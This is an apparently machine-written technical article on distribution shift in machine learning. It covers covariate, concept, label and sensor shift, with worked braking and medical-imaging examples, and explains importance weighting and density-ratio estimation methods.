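# Covariate, concept and sensor shift: how the distribution of actions given observations changes between source and target domains

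## Inputs, sensors and actions in two domains

Distribution shift is a difference in probabilities between the setting where a machine-learning system's training data was collected and the setting where the system is used. The system, or learner, relies on patterns in its training data that link each input to a likely label or action. These patterns can fail in a new setting because different inputs occur there, because the right response to a given situation has changed, or because the instrument that supplies the inputs records the same situation differently. Some of the training data usually remains useful, but how much, and after what correction, depends on which of these changes has occurred.

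Suppose a car maker wants a car that brakes the way people do. It records drivers in a fleet of cars with a radar in the front bumper. Every tenth of a second, it logs the radar's distance to the vehicle ahead and whether the driver pressed the brake. An algorithm fits a function from distance to braking, and the maker puts that function into a cheaper car, where a camera behind the windscreen estimates the distance from images and tends to overestimate it in rain. Traffic and good driving are the same for both cars, but when the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, the camera can estimate 30 metres, so the cheaper car brakes late.

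The car maker uses behaviour cloning, which is imitation by supervised learning. The recorded observation is the input and the demonstrator's action is the label. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) traces the method to a 1991 article by Pomerleau on neural networks for autonomous navigation, and contrasts it with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the demonstrator's goal. Behaviour cloning doesn't require a model of why people brake, so nothing in the fitted function indicates that the sensor has changed.

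### Notation

The *state*, x, is the actual situation, such as how far ahead the next vehicle is, how fast the gap is closing and whether the road is wet. The *reading*, o, is what the learner's sensor or record shows about the state, and it is normally the learner's input. The *action*, a, is what the learner must choose or predict; in a classification problem it is the label. The *source domain*, with probabilities written p, supplies the labelled data or demonstrations. The *target domain*, with probabilities written q, is where the learner must perform. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, reserve the name "domain adaptation" for pairs of domains that share the same possible inputs and outputs and differ only in their probabilities. The two cars fit this definition if both sensors give a distance in metres, but not if the input changes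 from distances to raw video.

The joint distribution in the source is a product of three factors:

p(x, o, a) = p(x) p(o|x) p(a|x)

Here p(x) is the frequency of each traffic situation. The *sensor model*, p(o|x), gives the probability of each reading in each state, and the *rule*, p(a|x), gives the probability of each action in each state (for an agent, the rule is its policy). Using the product assumes that the reading and the action are independent once the state is fixed. That is reasonable for a driver who looks through the windscreen and never at the radar's output. The assumption fails if the radar also triggers a dashboard warning light, or if x leaves out something that affects both reading and action, such as fog that blurs a camera's images and makes people brake early. In that case, x has to include the fog.

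Behaviour cloning estimates p(a|o), the distribution of actions given a reading. A reading usually leaves several states open, so this distribution is an average of the rule over those states:

p(a|o) = Σₓ p(a|x) p(x|o), where p(x|o) is proportional to p(x) p(o|x)

All three factors appear on the right-hand side, so a change in any one of them can make q(a|o), which the new car needs, differ from p(a|o), which the old log provides.

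### Four shifts

Covariate, concept and observation-model shift each change one factor of the product and keep the other two fixed. Label shift comes from factoring the joint distribution in the opposite order, into the frequency of each label and the distribution of inputs given that label.

| Shift | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each state occurs | The rule and the sensor model | Drivers logged on motorways, car sold in cities |
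| Concept shift | The rule | State frequencies and the sensor model | A new law requires longer gaps, so people brake earlier in the same traffic |
| Observation-model shift | The sensor model | State frequencies and the rule | A camera replaces the radar |
| Label shift | How often each label occurs | The distribution of inputs given the label | Better maintenance makes machine faults rarer, but a faulty machine looks as it did before |

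Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives a standard example of covariate shift. The task is to predict from a person's smoking habits whether they will get lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how common each habit is, but not the risk that goes with it, so a correct model of the risk needs no revision. Kouw and Loog illustrate concept shift with a prognosis for flu patients that has two classes, "remission" and "complications". If doctors later count more conditions as complications, the same patient can get a different label.

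Label shift suits problems in which the label produces the input, as a fault produces a vibration or a disease produces symptoms. It fits braking badly because the traffic produces the action, so anything that makes braking more common must act through the traffic or the rule. By Bayes' rule, p(a|x) is proportional to p(a) p(x|a), so when the label frequencies change, the probability of a label given the input generally changes too. An analyst who models labels given inputs will then find that both the inputs and the rule have changed, although the change in label frequencies caused both.

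Real domains seldom differ in only one factor. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same social-science experiments, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The laboratories followed a common protocol and measured outcomes in the same way, so differences in measurement are an unlikely explanation for differences in results. Prediction intervals that corrected for covariates such as age, gender, education and political ideology still missed the target site's result too often, because the distribution of outcomes given those covariates had also changed. On the standardised measures that Jin and colleagues propose, this remaining shift was often smaller than the covariate shift. They caution that the pattern may not hold outside settings where experimenters try to replicate one another's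 work.

### Which input has shifted

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule for choosing actions from them does not, so whether a change of domain qualifies depends on what the learner receives as input. If the learner receives the state x itself, moving from motorways to cities changes p(x) but not p(a|x), which is covariate shift. If it receives a noisy distance reading o instead, the same move also changes p(x|o), because an ambiguous reading is more likely to come from a vehicle close ahead in dense city traffic. This generally changes p(a|o), in which case the move is not covariate shift with respect to the reading. It is covariate shift under both choices of input when the reading determines everything about the state that matters for the action.

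Much of the literature writes x for whatever the learner receives, which obscures the distinction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, when contrast and brightness differ. Strictly, this is covariate shift in the pixels only if a given image calls for the same label at any hour, and it may not. A black patch in the middle of an image is quite likely to be a dark vehicle or a tunnel entrance by day and empty road at night. If lighting counts as part of how the camera renders a scene, the change from day to night is better described as an observation-model shift.

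Storkey calls this case "domain shift". He postulates an unchanging hidden variable x₀ on which the label depends, and an observed variable x = f(x₀), where the map f can differ between training and test. His example is correcting pixel intensities so that photographs of a similar scene from two cameras become comparable. The sensor model p(o|x) generalises his map by allowing noise, which affects what can be repaired. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* mentions a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit, and cameras that produce blurred images. A formula can correct the unit mismatch, but blur can destroy the information that the action depended on.

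### Data, overlap and identification

The learner usually has labelled source data, in which each reading is paired with an action, and unlabelled readings from the target domain. Sometimes it also has a few target labels. Jin and colleagues study the case with no target labels, where the learner observes everything in the source but only covariates in the target. In his closing comments to the 2009 volume, Storkey remarks that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would use predictions from this setting without ever validating them in the test domain, so some target information will have to be available at some stage.

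*Overlap* requires that whatever occurs in the target also occurs in the source with positive probability. If the fleet never drove on ice, the log is compatible with every rule for braking on ice. Chen and Xia (2026) formalise this in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. A conditional probability is unique only up to sets of inputs that have probability zero in the source. If the target gives such a set positive probability, the source conditional is arbitrary there, so the usual measure of concept shift, the average gap between the source and target rules over target inputs, has no definite value. Chen and Xia instead use entropic optimal transport to pair each source input with mostly nearby target inputs, then compare the label distributions across each pair. This gives a well-defined number, but it measures how labels differ between neighbouring inputs in the two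 domains rather than at the same input.

Two domains can overlap in their states without overlapping in their sensor readings, and vice versa. A new camera can output values that the radar never produced, even on roads the fleet has often driven. A sensor noisy enough to give any reading in any state guarantees overlap in the readings, even if the fleet never drove on ice. Etesami and Geiger assume that distributions have full support, meaning that every value has positive density, and note that this assumption is common but not trivial.

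A quantity is *identified* if the data's distribution and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. This does not depend on sample size, because the definition treats the distribution as known, as it would be with unlimited data of the same kind. Kouw and Loog's example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, with numbers invented here, illustrates how identification can fail. At the old hospital, 20% of patients have a lesion. The old scanner shows a bright spot for 90% of patients with a lesion and 10% of those without one, so spots appear on 26% of scans, and 69% of patients with a spot have a lesion. At the new hospital, spots appear on 50% of scans, and none of the scans are labelled.

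One explanation is that half the patients there have lesions and the new scanner behaves like the old one. Another is that the patients are no different, but the new scanner shows spots for 40% of people without lesions. Both explanations match the observed 50% exactly, but the probability that a spot means a lesion is 90% under the first and 36% under the second. The unlabelled scans alone therefore can't determine the probability the doctors need. Assuming that the scanner is unchanged would determine it, but if the second explanation is the true one, this "correction" raises the estimate from 69% to 90% when the right figure is 36%, which is worse than leaving the estimate alone.

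*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) notes that when the distribution of inputs given the label changes, source data and target inputs generally do not identify the new distribution without further constraints. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a change in the distribution of the label given a learned representation of the input when target labels are missing. For concept shift, Kouw and Loog explain that estimating how one variable depends on another requires observing both together. In Etesami and Geiger's setting, however, the equations can narrow the unknown rule to a set of candidates, and a small set may be enough to act on.

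### Where the terms come from

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), a paper on samples whose covariates follow a different distribution from the population's. Statisticians had long studied the wider problem as selection bias or incomplete data. In the 2009 volume, Shimodaira recalled that someone at a workshop had asked why it was called covariate shift. He answered that he had coined the term for the paper's title, and conceded that it had evidently failed to indicate the context.

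That volume gathered the machine-learning work under the heading "dataset shift", which means any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and test. In a chapter there, Storkey sorted the cases into six classes by the causal process behind them, and one class is changes in measurement. The term "sensor-shift" comes from Etesami and Geiger, who studied learning from demonstrations when the demonstrator, the observer recording the demonstrator and the agent being trained all have different sensors. Their motivating example is drone footage of motorways, which does not show the indicator lights that the drivers were responding to.

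Several of these terms have more than one meaning, and "concept drift" is used the least consistently. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses it as a synonym for concept shift, in which the distribution of labels given inputs changes but the distribution of inputs does not. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses it for any change over time in the joint distribution, which includes covariate shift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also uses the broad sense, and counts sensor changes among the causes. It reports that many authors call a change in the distribution of labels given inputs "real drift" and a change in the distribution of inputs "virtual drift", while some use "concept shift" for an abrupt change and "concept drift" for a continuous one.

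"Conditional shift" has two nearly opposite meanings. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses the term for a change in the inputs given the label, with the label frequencies fixed. Jin and colleagues use it for a change in the outcome given the covariates, which is close to concept shift. Label shift is also called "prior shift", "prior probability shift" and "target shift", where "target" means the variable to predict, not the target domain.

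## What each kind of shift does to the distribution of actions given an input

Behaviour cloning learns the average p(a|o), which can change when the state frequencies, the sensor model or the rule changes. Each of these three changes affects the data differently.

### Deriving the average

The law of total probability splits the distribution of actions given a reading by state:

p(a|o) = Σₓ p(a|x, o) p(x|o)

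This step needs no assumption. Replacing p(a|x, o) with the rule p(a|x) then gives the formula stated earlier, where p(x|o) comes from Bayes' rule. The replacement is valid only if the action is independent of the learner's reading given the state.

Statisticians who study measurement error call the condition "surrogacy". *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (Li, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2026) uses it in epidemiology, where a questionnaire might stand in for a person's true physical activity. Among people with the same true activity, the error in the questionnaire must be unrelated to their health outcome. Recall bias breaks this condition. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) explains that people who have fallen ill may remember more of their medical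 history than healthy people do, so the record depends on the outcome as well as on the history.

In Etesami and Geiger's model, the demonstrator acts on a private sensor reading that the learner never receives. The condition still holds because the two sensors err independently given the state, but p(a|x) averages over what the demonstrator perceived. If a driver's windscreen fogs up, p(a|x) changes even if the driver responds to each view of the road as before. In this notation, a change in the demonstrator's perception therefore counts as a changed rule.

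Medical imaging has a similar model, with the patient's anatomy as the hidden state. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses the names "population shift", "acquisition shift" and "annotation shift" for what are roughly changes in p(x), p(o|x) and p(a|x), respectively.

### An icy road

Suppose a road is icy 20% of the time. A sensor reads "ice" or "dry" and is right 90% of the time in either state. The driver, who looks at the road and not the sensor, brakes with probability 0.9 on ice and 0.1 otherwise.

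Out of 1,000 moments, 200 are icy, and 180 of those produce an "ice" reading. The other 800 are dry, but 80 of them also produce an "ice" reading. The driver brakes in 162 of the 180 icy moments and 8 of the 80 dry ones. So the driver brakes in 170 of the 260 moments with an "ice" reading, a probability of 0.65. The table repeats the calculation after changing one factor at a time.

| Domain | Share of "ice" readings | Braking given "ice" | Braking given "dry" |
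|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 26% | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Ice half of the time | 50% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Sensor accuracy falls to 70% | 38% | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Driver brakes on only half of icy occasions | 26% | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Bayes' theorem in odds form shows where each factor enters. In the source, the odds of ice before any reading are 1 to 4. An "ice" reading is nine times as likely on ice as on a dry road, so it raises the odds to 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69. More frequent ice changes the starting odds, and a worse sensor lowers the multiplier from nine to 2.3. The action rule is used only in the last step, which weights 0.9 and 0.1 by the probabilities of ice and no ice. If that rule stays the same, no change in the weather or the sensor can move the result above 0.9 or below 0.1.

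A learner that keeps its source predictions after the sensor deteriorates will overestimate the higher probability and underestimate the lower one. It predicts 0.65 and 0.12 for the two readings, while the correct values are 0.39 and 0.18. Luijken and colleagues showed this effect in simulations with a million patients, keeping the population the same and changing only how one predictor of a disease was measured. When the new measurement was noisier than the one used to fit the model, the predicted risks were too extreme.

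The driver's behaviour did not change in that row of the table. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) makes the same point about drivers who brake according to road friction, which the learner observes only through noisy signs such as wheel slip. The action that behaviour cloning picks for a given observation depends on how those signs relate to friction, so a new measuring system can change that action even when the expert's rule stays the same.

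### When only the states change

Like the earlier move from motorways to cities, moving the car to a colder region is covariate shift for a learner that observes the road itself, because the probability of braking on ice stays at 0.9. But it isn't covariate shift for a learner that has only the sensor, because the probability of braking given a reading of "ice" rises from 0.65 to 0.82.

Doctors know this effect from diagnostic tests. In an example from *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a positive result is correct 82% of the time when half of the people tested have the condition, but only 19% of the time when 5% have it.

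For continuous quantities, the best estimate of a true value from a noisy measurement depends on the spread of the true values as well as their average. The estimate should be closer to the average than the measurement is, especially when true values vary little compared with the noise. In one setting that Li and colleagues simulate, the true values have a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 1.44, so each extra unit of measured exposure predicts 0.41 extra units of true exposure. If the true values had a variance of 1.5, the figure would be 0.51. A researcher who applies the correction from this more varied group to the original one will underestimate the effect of the exposure by about 20%, even though the instrument behaves the same in both groups.

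Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves a general version of this result for inputs that lose information, such as when an analyst drops a column or groups values together. When covariate shift holds for the full input, it also holds for the reduced input under every possible target (with overlap) only if the reduced input gives the same label probabilities as the full one. The proof considers a target made up of only part of the source, which in the braking example could be the icy moments alone. The probability of braking given an "ice" reading is then 0.9 in the target, compared with 0.65 in the source, where the reading covers both icy and dry moments.

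Tasche also notes that label shift doesn't have this weakness. If the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same, so does the distribution of any summary of those inputs given the label. The same is true of noisy readings from a stable sensor. An analyst with good reason to assume label shift can therefore work with a crude input, whereas assuming covariate shift requires an argument about the particular input the learner receives.

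### When only the rule changes

In the last row of the table, the share of "ice" readings is 26%, the same as in the source, because the distribution of readings, Σₓ p(x) p(o|x), does not depend on the rule. A driver could stop braking on ice altogether without changing the sensor readings, so a monitor that checks only the readings would not detect the change.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the general argument that any statistic calculated from the inputs alone keeps the same distribution if the inputs do. This includes a model's confidence and the disagreement between several models, since both are functions of the input. When the study changed only the relation between inputs and outcomes, none of its label-free measures changed at all.

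*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) compares the two situations using a detector that averages a model's estimated errors over many inputs. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a shifted set above an unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance. With 10,000 images, it scored 0.955 when blur, noise and similar defects had altered the images, and exactly 0.500 when only the labels had changed. In a separate test on share prices, a monitor that used returns as they arrived, which amount to early labels, scored 0.796.

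The argument applies to a single decision whose input does not depend on earlier actions. In a sequential task, a changed rule can show up in the states it leads to. For example, a driver who brakes later will also follow other cars more closely, and the distance sensor will record smaller gaps. But those readings alone don't show whether the driver or the traffic changed.

### One set of readings, several explanations

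Now suppose that 38% of target readings are "ice", compared with 26% in the source, and that there are no target labels. Even if the driver's rule is the same, at least three explanations fit the 38% figure, just as more than one fits the unlabelled scans from the new MRI scanner.

| Explanation | Frequency of ice | Sensor accuracy | Braking given "ice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift in the reading | 28% | 94% on ice, 84% on dry road | 0.65 |
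| More frequent ice | 35% | 90% | 0.76 |
| Worse sensor | 20% | 70% | 0.39 |

Covariate shift in the reading leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, but with a fixed rule it requires the weather and the sensor to change together in just the right proportion, so assuming it is less cautious than it looks. It arises more naturally when someone selects the data by the reading, for example if cars upload a recording more often after an "ice" reading. The uploaded data then contain more "ice" readings, but the probability of braking given each reading stays the same.

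The figure of 0.39 also depends on the worse sensor erring equally often on icy and dry roads. If it still detects 90% of ice but gives false alarms on 25% of dry moments, the share of "ice" readings is again 38%, but the probability of braking given "ice" is 0.48. If the frequency of ice and both error rates can all change, this probability can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9. If the rule can change too, any probability is possible. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that this holds even when the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, because the target labels could still be anything.

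*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) gives a continuous example in which a sensor measures the quantity to be predicted. Suppose true values in the source average 0 with a variance of 1, and the sensor adds noise with a variance of 1. The best prediction from a reading z is then z/2. In the target, readings average 2 and have a variance of 2. If the sensor is stable, true values must average 2, and the best prediction is z/2 + 1. Under covariate shift, the best prediction remains z/2, and true values average 1. No number of unlabelled readings can distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same distribution of readings.

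The learner's performance in the target is ambiguous too. A copy of the driver that brakes on "ice" and not on "dry" agrees with the driver 82% of the time in the source. In the target it would agree 79% of the time under covariate shift in the reading, 82% with more frequent ice and 66% with the worse sensor. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the classifier, unlabelled target data determine its accuracy only when the assumptions about the shift already determine the target's label probabilities. In the paper's example with two bell-shaped classes, the same target inputs fit both covariate shift and label shift. A method that estimates the error correctly there under one of these assumptions gets it wrong under the other, for every classifier.

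More detailed readings can rule out some explanations. Suppose the sensor had a third reading, "unsure", which it gave 20% of the time on both icy and dry roads. A change in the weather alone could not change the share of "unsure" readings, so a rise to 35% would show that the sensor had changed. If the share stayed at 20%, the sensor's other error rates might still have changed.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) uses the much greater detail in medical images in a similar way. Its method estimates how common the disease is in the new images and resamples the old ones to match. It attributes the shift to disease frequency if the two sets then look alike, and to a change in the images themselves if they don't. On chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, it identified shifts in label frequency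 85% of the time with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. When the scanner or image source had changed, it was right 89% of the time with 500 images (250 exams for mammograms).

These results depend on a short list of possible causes, which omits a change in how doctors label a given image. Such a change would not alter the images. When the method finds that the images have changed, it also cannot distinguish a different patient population from a different scanner, and the braking example requires separating those explanations. Roschewitz and colleagues also warn against correcting for disease frequency when the scanner is responsible, which is the mistake in the MRI example.

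### Evidence that would decide

One option is to fit the old sensor alongside the new one in some of the target cars and collect *paired readings*. Assuming the old sensor still works as it did, it would read "ice" 38% of the time if ice has become more frequent, and 26% if the only change is that the new sensor is worse. The figure would be 32% under the mixed explanation in the table, where ice is present on 28% of occasions. A few hundred readings would be enough to distinguish 26% from 38%, without any record of what the driver did.

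In a *sensor test*, testers measure the accuracy directly by driving the car over surfaces whose condition they know. On 50 icy patches, a sensor that is 90% accurate reads "ice" about 45 times, and one that is 70% accurate about 35 times. Etesami and Geiger assume that the learner has this kind of knowledge, and suggest that it could come from experiments or from the physics of the sensor. Anyone who knows the sensor's error rates can also calculate the frequency of ice from the share of "ice" readings, provided that the sensor is better than chance. But neither paired readings nor a sensor test can show whether drivers have started to respond to ice differently.

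A few labels, each recording whether the driver braked after an "ice" reading in the target domain, can help distinguish these shifts. In 20 such moments, the driver would be expected to brake about 8 times if the sensor is worse, 13 times under covariate shift in the reading and 15 times if ice is more frequent. So 20 labels will often expose a bad sensor, but distinguishing the last two cases, with braking rates of 0.65 and 0.76, takes about 140 labels for an 80% chance of success in a standard test at the 5% level.

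Whatever the cause of the shift, the learner can estimate the probability it needs from labels, but labels don't always identify the cause. The probability of braking given "ice" is 0.39 with the 70% sensor and 0.38 with the changed driver, too close to tell apart with any realistic number of labelled "ice" readings. Unlabelled readings separate the two easily, because "ice" makes up 38% of them with the 70% sensor and 26% with the changed driver. The cause matters for the repair, because replacing the sensor would bring the probability back to 0.65 in the first case but do nothing in the second.

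## Reweighting when only the inputs change

When covariate shift holds for the reading itself, the learner can estimate its target error without target labels by giving more weight to source examples whose readings are more common in the target than in the source.

### The weighting identity

Let ℓ(f(o), a) be the loss when a predictor f receives the reading o and the correct action is a. It might be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of f is its average loss, which in the target is

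R_q(f) = Σ q(o) q(a|o) ℓ(f(o), a)

where the sum runs over all readings and actions. Under covariate shift, p(a|o) can replace q(a|o). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(o) then gives

R_q(f) = Σ p(o) p(a|o) w(o) ℓ(f(o), a), where w(o) = q(o)/p(o)

The right-hand side is a source average in which each example counts w(o) times, where w(o) is the *importance weight*. Replacing q(a|o) with p(a|o) assumes that the two are equal for every reading that occurs in the target. Dividing by p(o) assumes overlap, meaning that p(o) is positive wherever q(o) is.

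In the icy road example, "ice" readings made up 26% of the source and 38% of the target, so the weights are 0.38/0.26 = 1.46 for "ice" and 0.62/0.74 = 0.84 for "dry". In 1,000 source moments, the copy of the driver that brakes on "ice" and not on "dry" disagrees with the driver 90 times after an "ice" reading and 90 times after a "dry" one, an error rate of 18%. Weighting these errors gives 90 × 1.46 + 90 × 0.84 = 207, or 21%, which matches the 79% accuracy found earlier for covariate shift in the reading.

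The weights depend only on the readings, so they would be the same if the sensor had deteriorated instead. The weighted estimate would still be 21%, but the copy's true error rate would be 34%. Other kinds of shift require weights that depend on the label or on a whole trajectory of readings and actions.

### When weights improve the fit

Importance-weighted training chooses the predictor with the smallest weighted average loss on the source examples, instead of the smallest unweighted average. Whether this improves the predictor depends on whether the learner's model can represent the true rule.

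Suppose that braking force equals the square of the closing speed plus random noise, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Source speeds are spread evenly over the whole scale and target speeds over its upper half, so the weights are 2 above 0.5 and 0 below. A learner that can only fit straight lines does much better with the weights. Given unlimited data, the weighted line's mean squared error against the true curve in the target is one sixteenth of the unweighted line's, because the unweighted line also has to fit slow approaches that never occur there. If the learner can fit quadratic curves, both fits converge on the true rule, but weighting discards half of the examples, so in large samples noise leaves the weighted fit with twice the error of the unweighted one.

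Shimodaira proved the general result for large samples in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. If the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true rule, the optimal weight is the ratio q(o)/p(o). If the model is correct, the most precise weighted-likelihood method is ordinary maximum likelihood, which weights all examples equally.

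*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows in a few lines why a correct model does not need weights. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the true distribution of actions has the smallest expected loss at every reading, because any other distribution adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions), which is never negative. Parameters that are best at every reading are also best on average, however often each reading occurs, so the same parameters minimize both the source risk and the target risk.

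Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, settled two questions that Shimodaira had left open: what happens with limited data, and whether some algorithm outside the weighted-likelihood family could do better. For a correct model, they proved that the unweighted fit's excess target risk is, with high probability, at most of the order

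Tr(I_q I_p⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of source examples, and I_p and I_q are the Fisher information matrices of the two domains, which measure how much the readings in each reveal about the model's parameters. The trace is large when target predictions depend on parameters about which source readings carry little information.

Ge and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so without target labels no algorithm can improve on the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. The result covers linear and logistic regression, among other models, and holds even if some weights are arbitrarily large. They showed that the unweighted fit can fail when the model is misspecified. In that setting, weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases if the weights are bounded.

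### Estimating the weights

We rarely know p(o) and q(o), but we usually have unlabelled readings from both domains. The usual methods use these readings to estimate the ratio of the densities directly. If we instead estimated each density separately and divided, a small error in a small denominator would produce a large error in the weight.

One way to estimate w(o) is to train a classifier to tell target readings from source readings. If the pool contains equal numbers of each, the probability that a reading o comes from the target is q(o)/(p(o) + q(o)), and the odds are w(o). On the icy road, a pool of 1,000 readings from each domain contains 380 target and 260 source readings of "ice", so the odds are 380 to 260, or 1.46. If the numbers are unequal, the learner multiplies the odds by the number of source readings and divides by the number of target readings.

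Huang and colleagues introduced *kernel mean matching* in 2006. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two readings are, to turn each reading into a long list of features. It then weights the source readings so that the weighted average of their features is as close as possible to the average for the target readings.

Two other methods fit a function ŵ(o), typically a weighted sum of kernels. KLIEP, by Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution q(o) to the reweighted source ŵ(o)p(o). This divergence depends on ŵ only through the average of log ŵ over target readings, so KLIEP maximises that average while keeping the average of ŵ over source readings at one.

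Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) instead minimised the squared error of ŵ over source readings. Expanding the square gives

½ E_p[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ] + constant

where E_p and E_q are averages over source and target readings. The unknown ratio w has disappeared from the terms that matter, because E_p[w ŵ] = E_q[ŵ]. They called this method least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF. Its unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the requirement that weights be non-negative and adds a penalty on large coefficients. The solution then comes from a single system of linear equations, after which the learner sets any negative weights to zero.

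| Method | What it minimises | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier odds | Log loss in telling target readings from source readings | A function, from the classifier's odds |
| Kernel mean matching | Distance between the average kernel features of the weighted source and the target | One weight per source reading |
| KLIEP | Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the reweighted source | A non-negative function |
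| uLSIF | Squared error of the ratio over source readings, plus a penalty | A function, with negative values set to zero |

With only two possible readings and plenty of data, all four methods give about 1.46 and 0.84. They differ when readings are continuous and some regions contain few source examples. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, point out that kernel mean matching, KLIEP and LSIF typically rely on the ratio being bounded. A classifier's odds can grow without limit as its probability approaches 1, but the theory for this method usually assumes the ratio has a particular parametric form.

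### How many examples the weights leave

Even exact weights can make a large sample behave like a small one. The standard measure of this is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where the sums run over the source examples. It equals n, the number of source examples, when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single example dominates. The average weight in the source is one, so in a large sample the effective sample size is about n/E_p[w²].

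Suppose source and target readings are both Gaussian with variance 1, and the source mean is 0 and the target mean is d. Dividing the target density by the source density gives w(o) = exp(d·o − d²/2). The average of w² over the source is exp(d²), so the effective fraction is exp(−d²).

The effective sample size of 10,000 source examples is about 3,700 at d = 1, about 180 at d = 2 and about one at d = 3. It falls because the weight concentrates on a small share of the examples. At d = 2, only about 230 of the 10,000 source readings exceed 2, but they carry half of the total weight because half of the target readings exceed 2. A source reading at 0 has a weight of 0.14, while one at 4 has a weight of 403.

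Small shifts in many features can have the same effect as a large shift in one. If ten independent features each move by half a standard deviation, the exponents add up to 2.5, and 10,000 examples are worth about 820.

However, an unbounded density ratio isn't necessarily a problem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log(x), so the weight grows without limit as x approaches zero. But the average squared weight over the source is only 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual one.

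The average squared weight also appears in the learning bounds of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010). They proved that the gap between a predictor's target risk and its weighted source estimate is at most of the order √(E_p[w²]/n), plus a term that depends on the largest weight and shrinks faster. The main term is one over the square root of the effective sample size. If the weights have no upper limit but their average square is finite, the bound shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8). Ge and colleagues obtained a faster rate, 1/n, by assuming a correct model, which these bounds don't require.

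The Gaussian readings show how much that assumption matters. Suppose the true rule is a straight line with constant noise, and the learner fits a straight line. The trace in the formula of Ge and colleagues is then 2 + d², compared with 2 if there is no shift. At d = 2, an unweighted fit needs three times as many examples as it would without the shift. In large samples, a weighted fit has exp(d²) times the error of the unweighted one, so at d = 2 it needs about 55 times as many examples as the unweighted fit to reach the same error. But if the true rule is curved, the unweighted line will be wrong in the target domain however many examples the learner has.

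### Flattened weights

A compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the unweighted fit and λ = 1 the fully weighted one. In the Gaussian example, the effective fraction becomes exp(−λ²d²), so with λ = ½ and d = 2 the 10,000 examples count as 3,700 instead of the 180 under full weighting. But the weighted source then resembles a Gaussian with mean λd = 1, halfway between the source and the target. A misspecified model will fit that intermediate population, which may not exist.

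The best exponent depends on how wrong the model is and how noisy the labels are, and the learner knows neither. Shimodaira proposed choosing it with an information criterion, and Sugiyama and colleagues (2007) proposed cross-validation that also applies importance weights to the held-out errors. The weights are needed because ordinary cross-validation estimates the error in the source domain.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, combine several exponents instead of choosing one. They fit a linear model at each λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then average the fits. They choose each fit's share in the average by minimising the sum of a proxy for bias and a penalty on variance. The proxy is the squared distance, over target inputs, between the averaged predictions and those of the fully weighted fit.

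Zhang and colleagues prove that if the linear model is misspecified, the error of their averaged fit approaches that of the best possible average of the candidate fits. If the model is correct and the variance penalty grows with the sample, the average concentrates on fits with little or no weighting. Both theorems assume that the true ratio has an upper limit and that the learner estimates it accurately enough.

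They tested the methods on real data by predicting 2024 birth weights in the United States from labelled 2016 records, using samples of 50 to 200 births. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they measured how far each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in that repetition.

| Labelled births | Averaging | No weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
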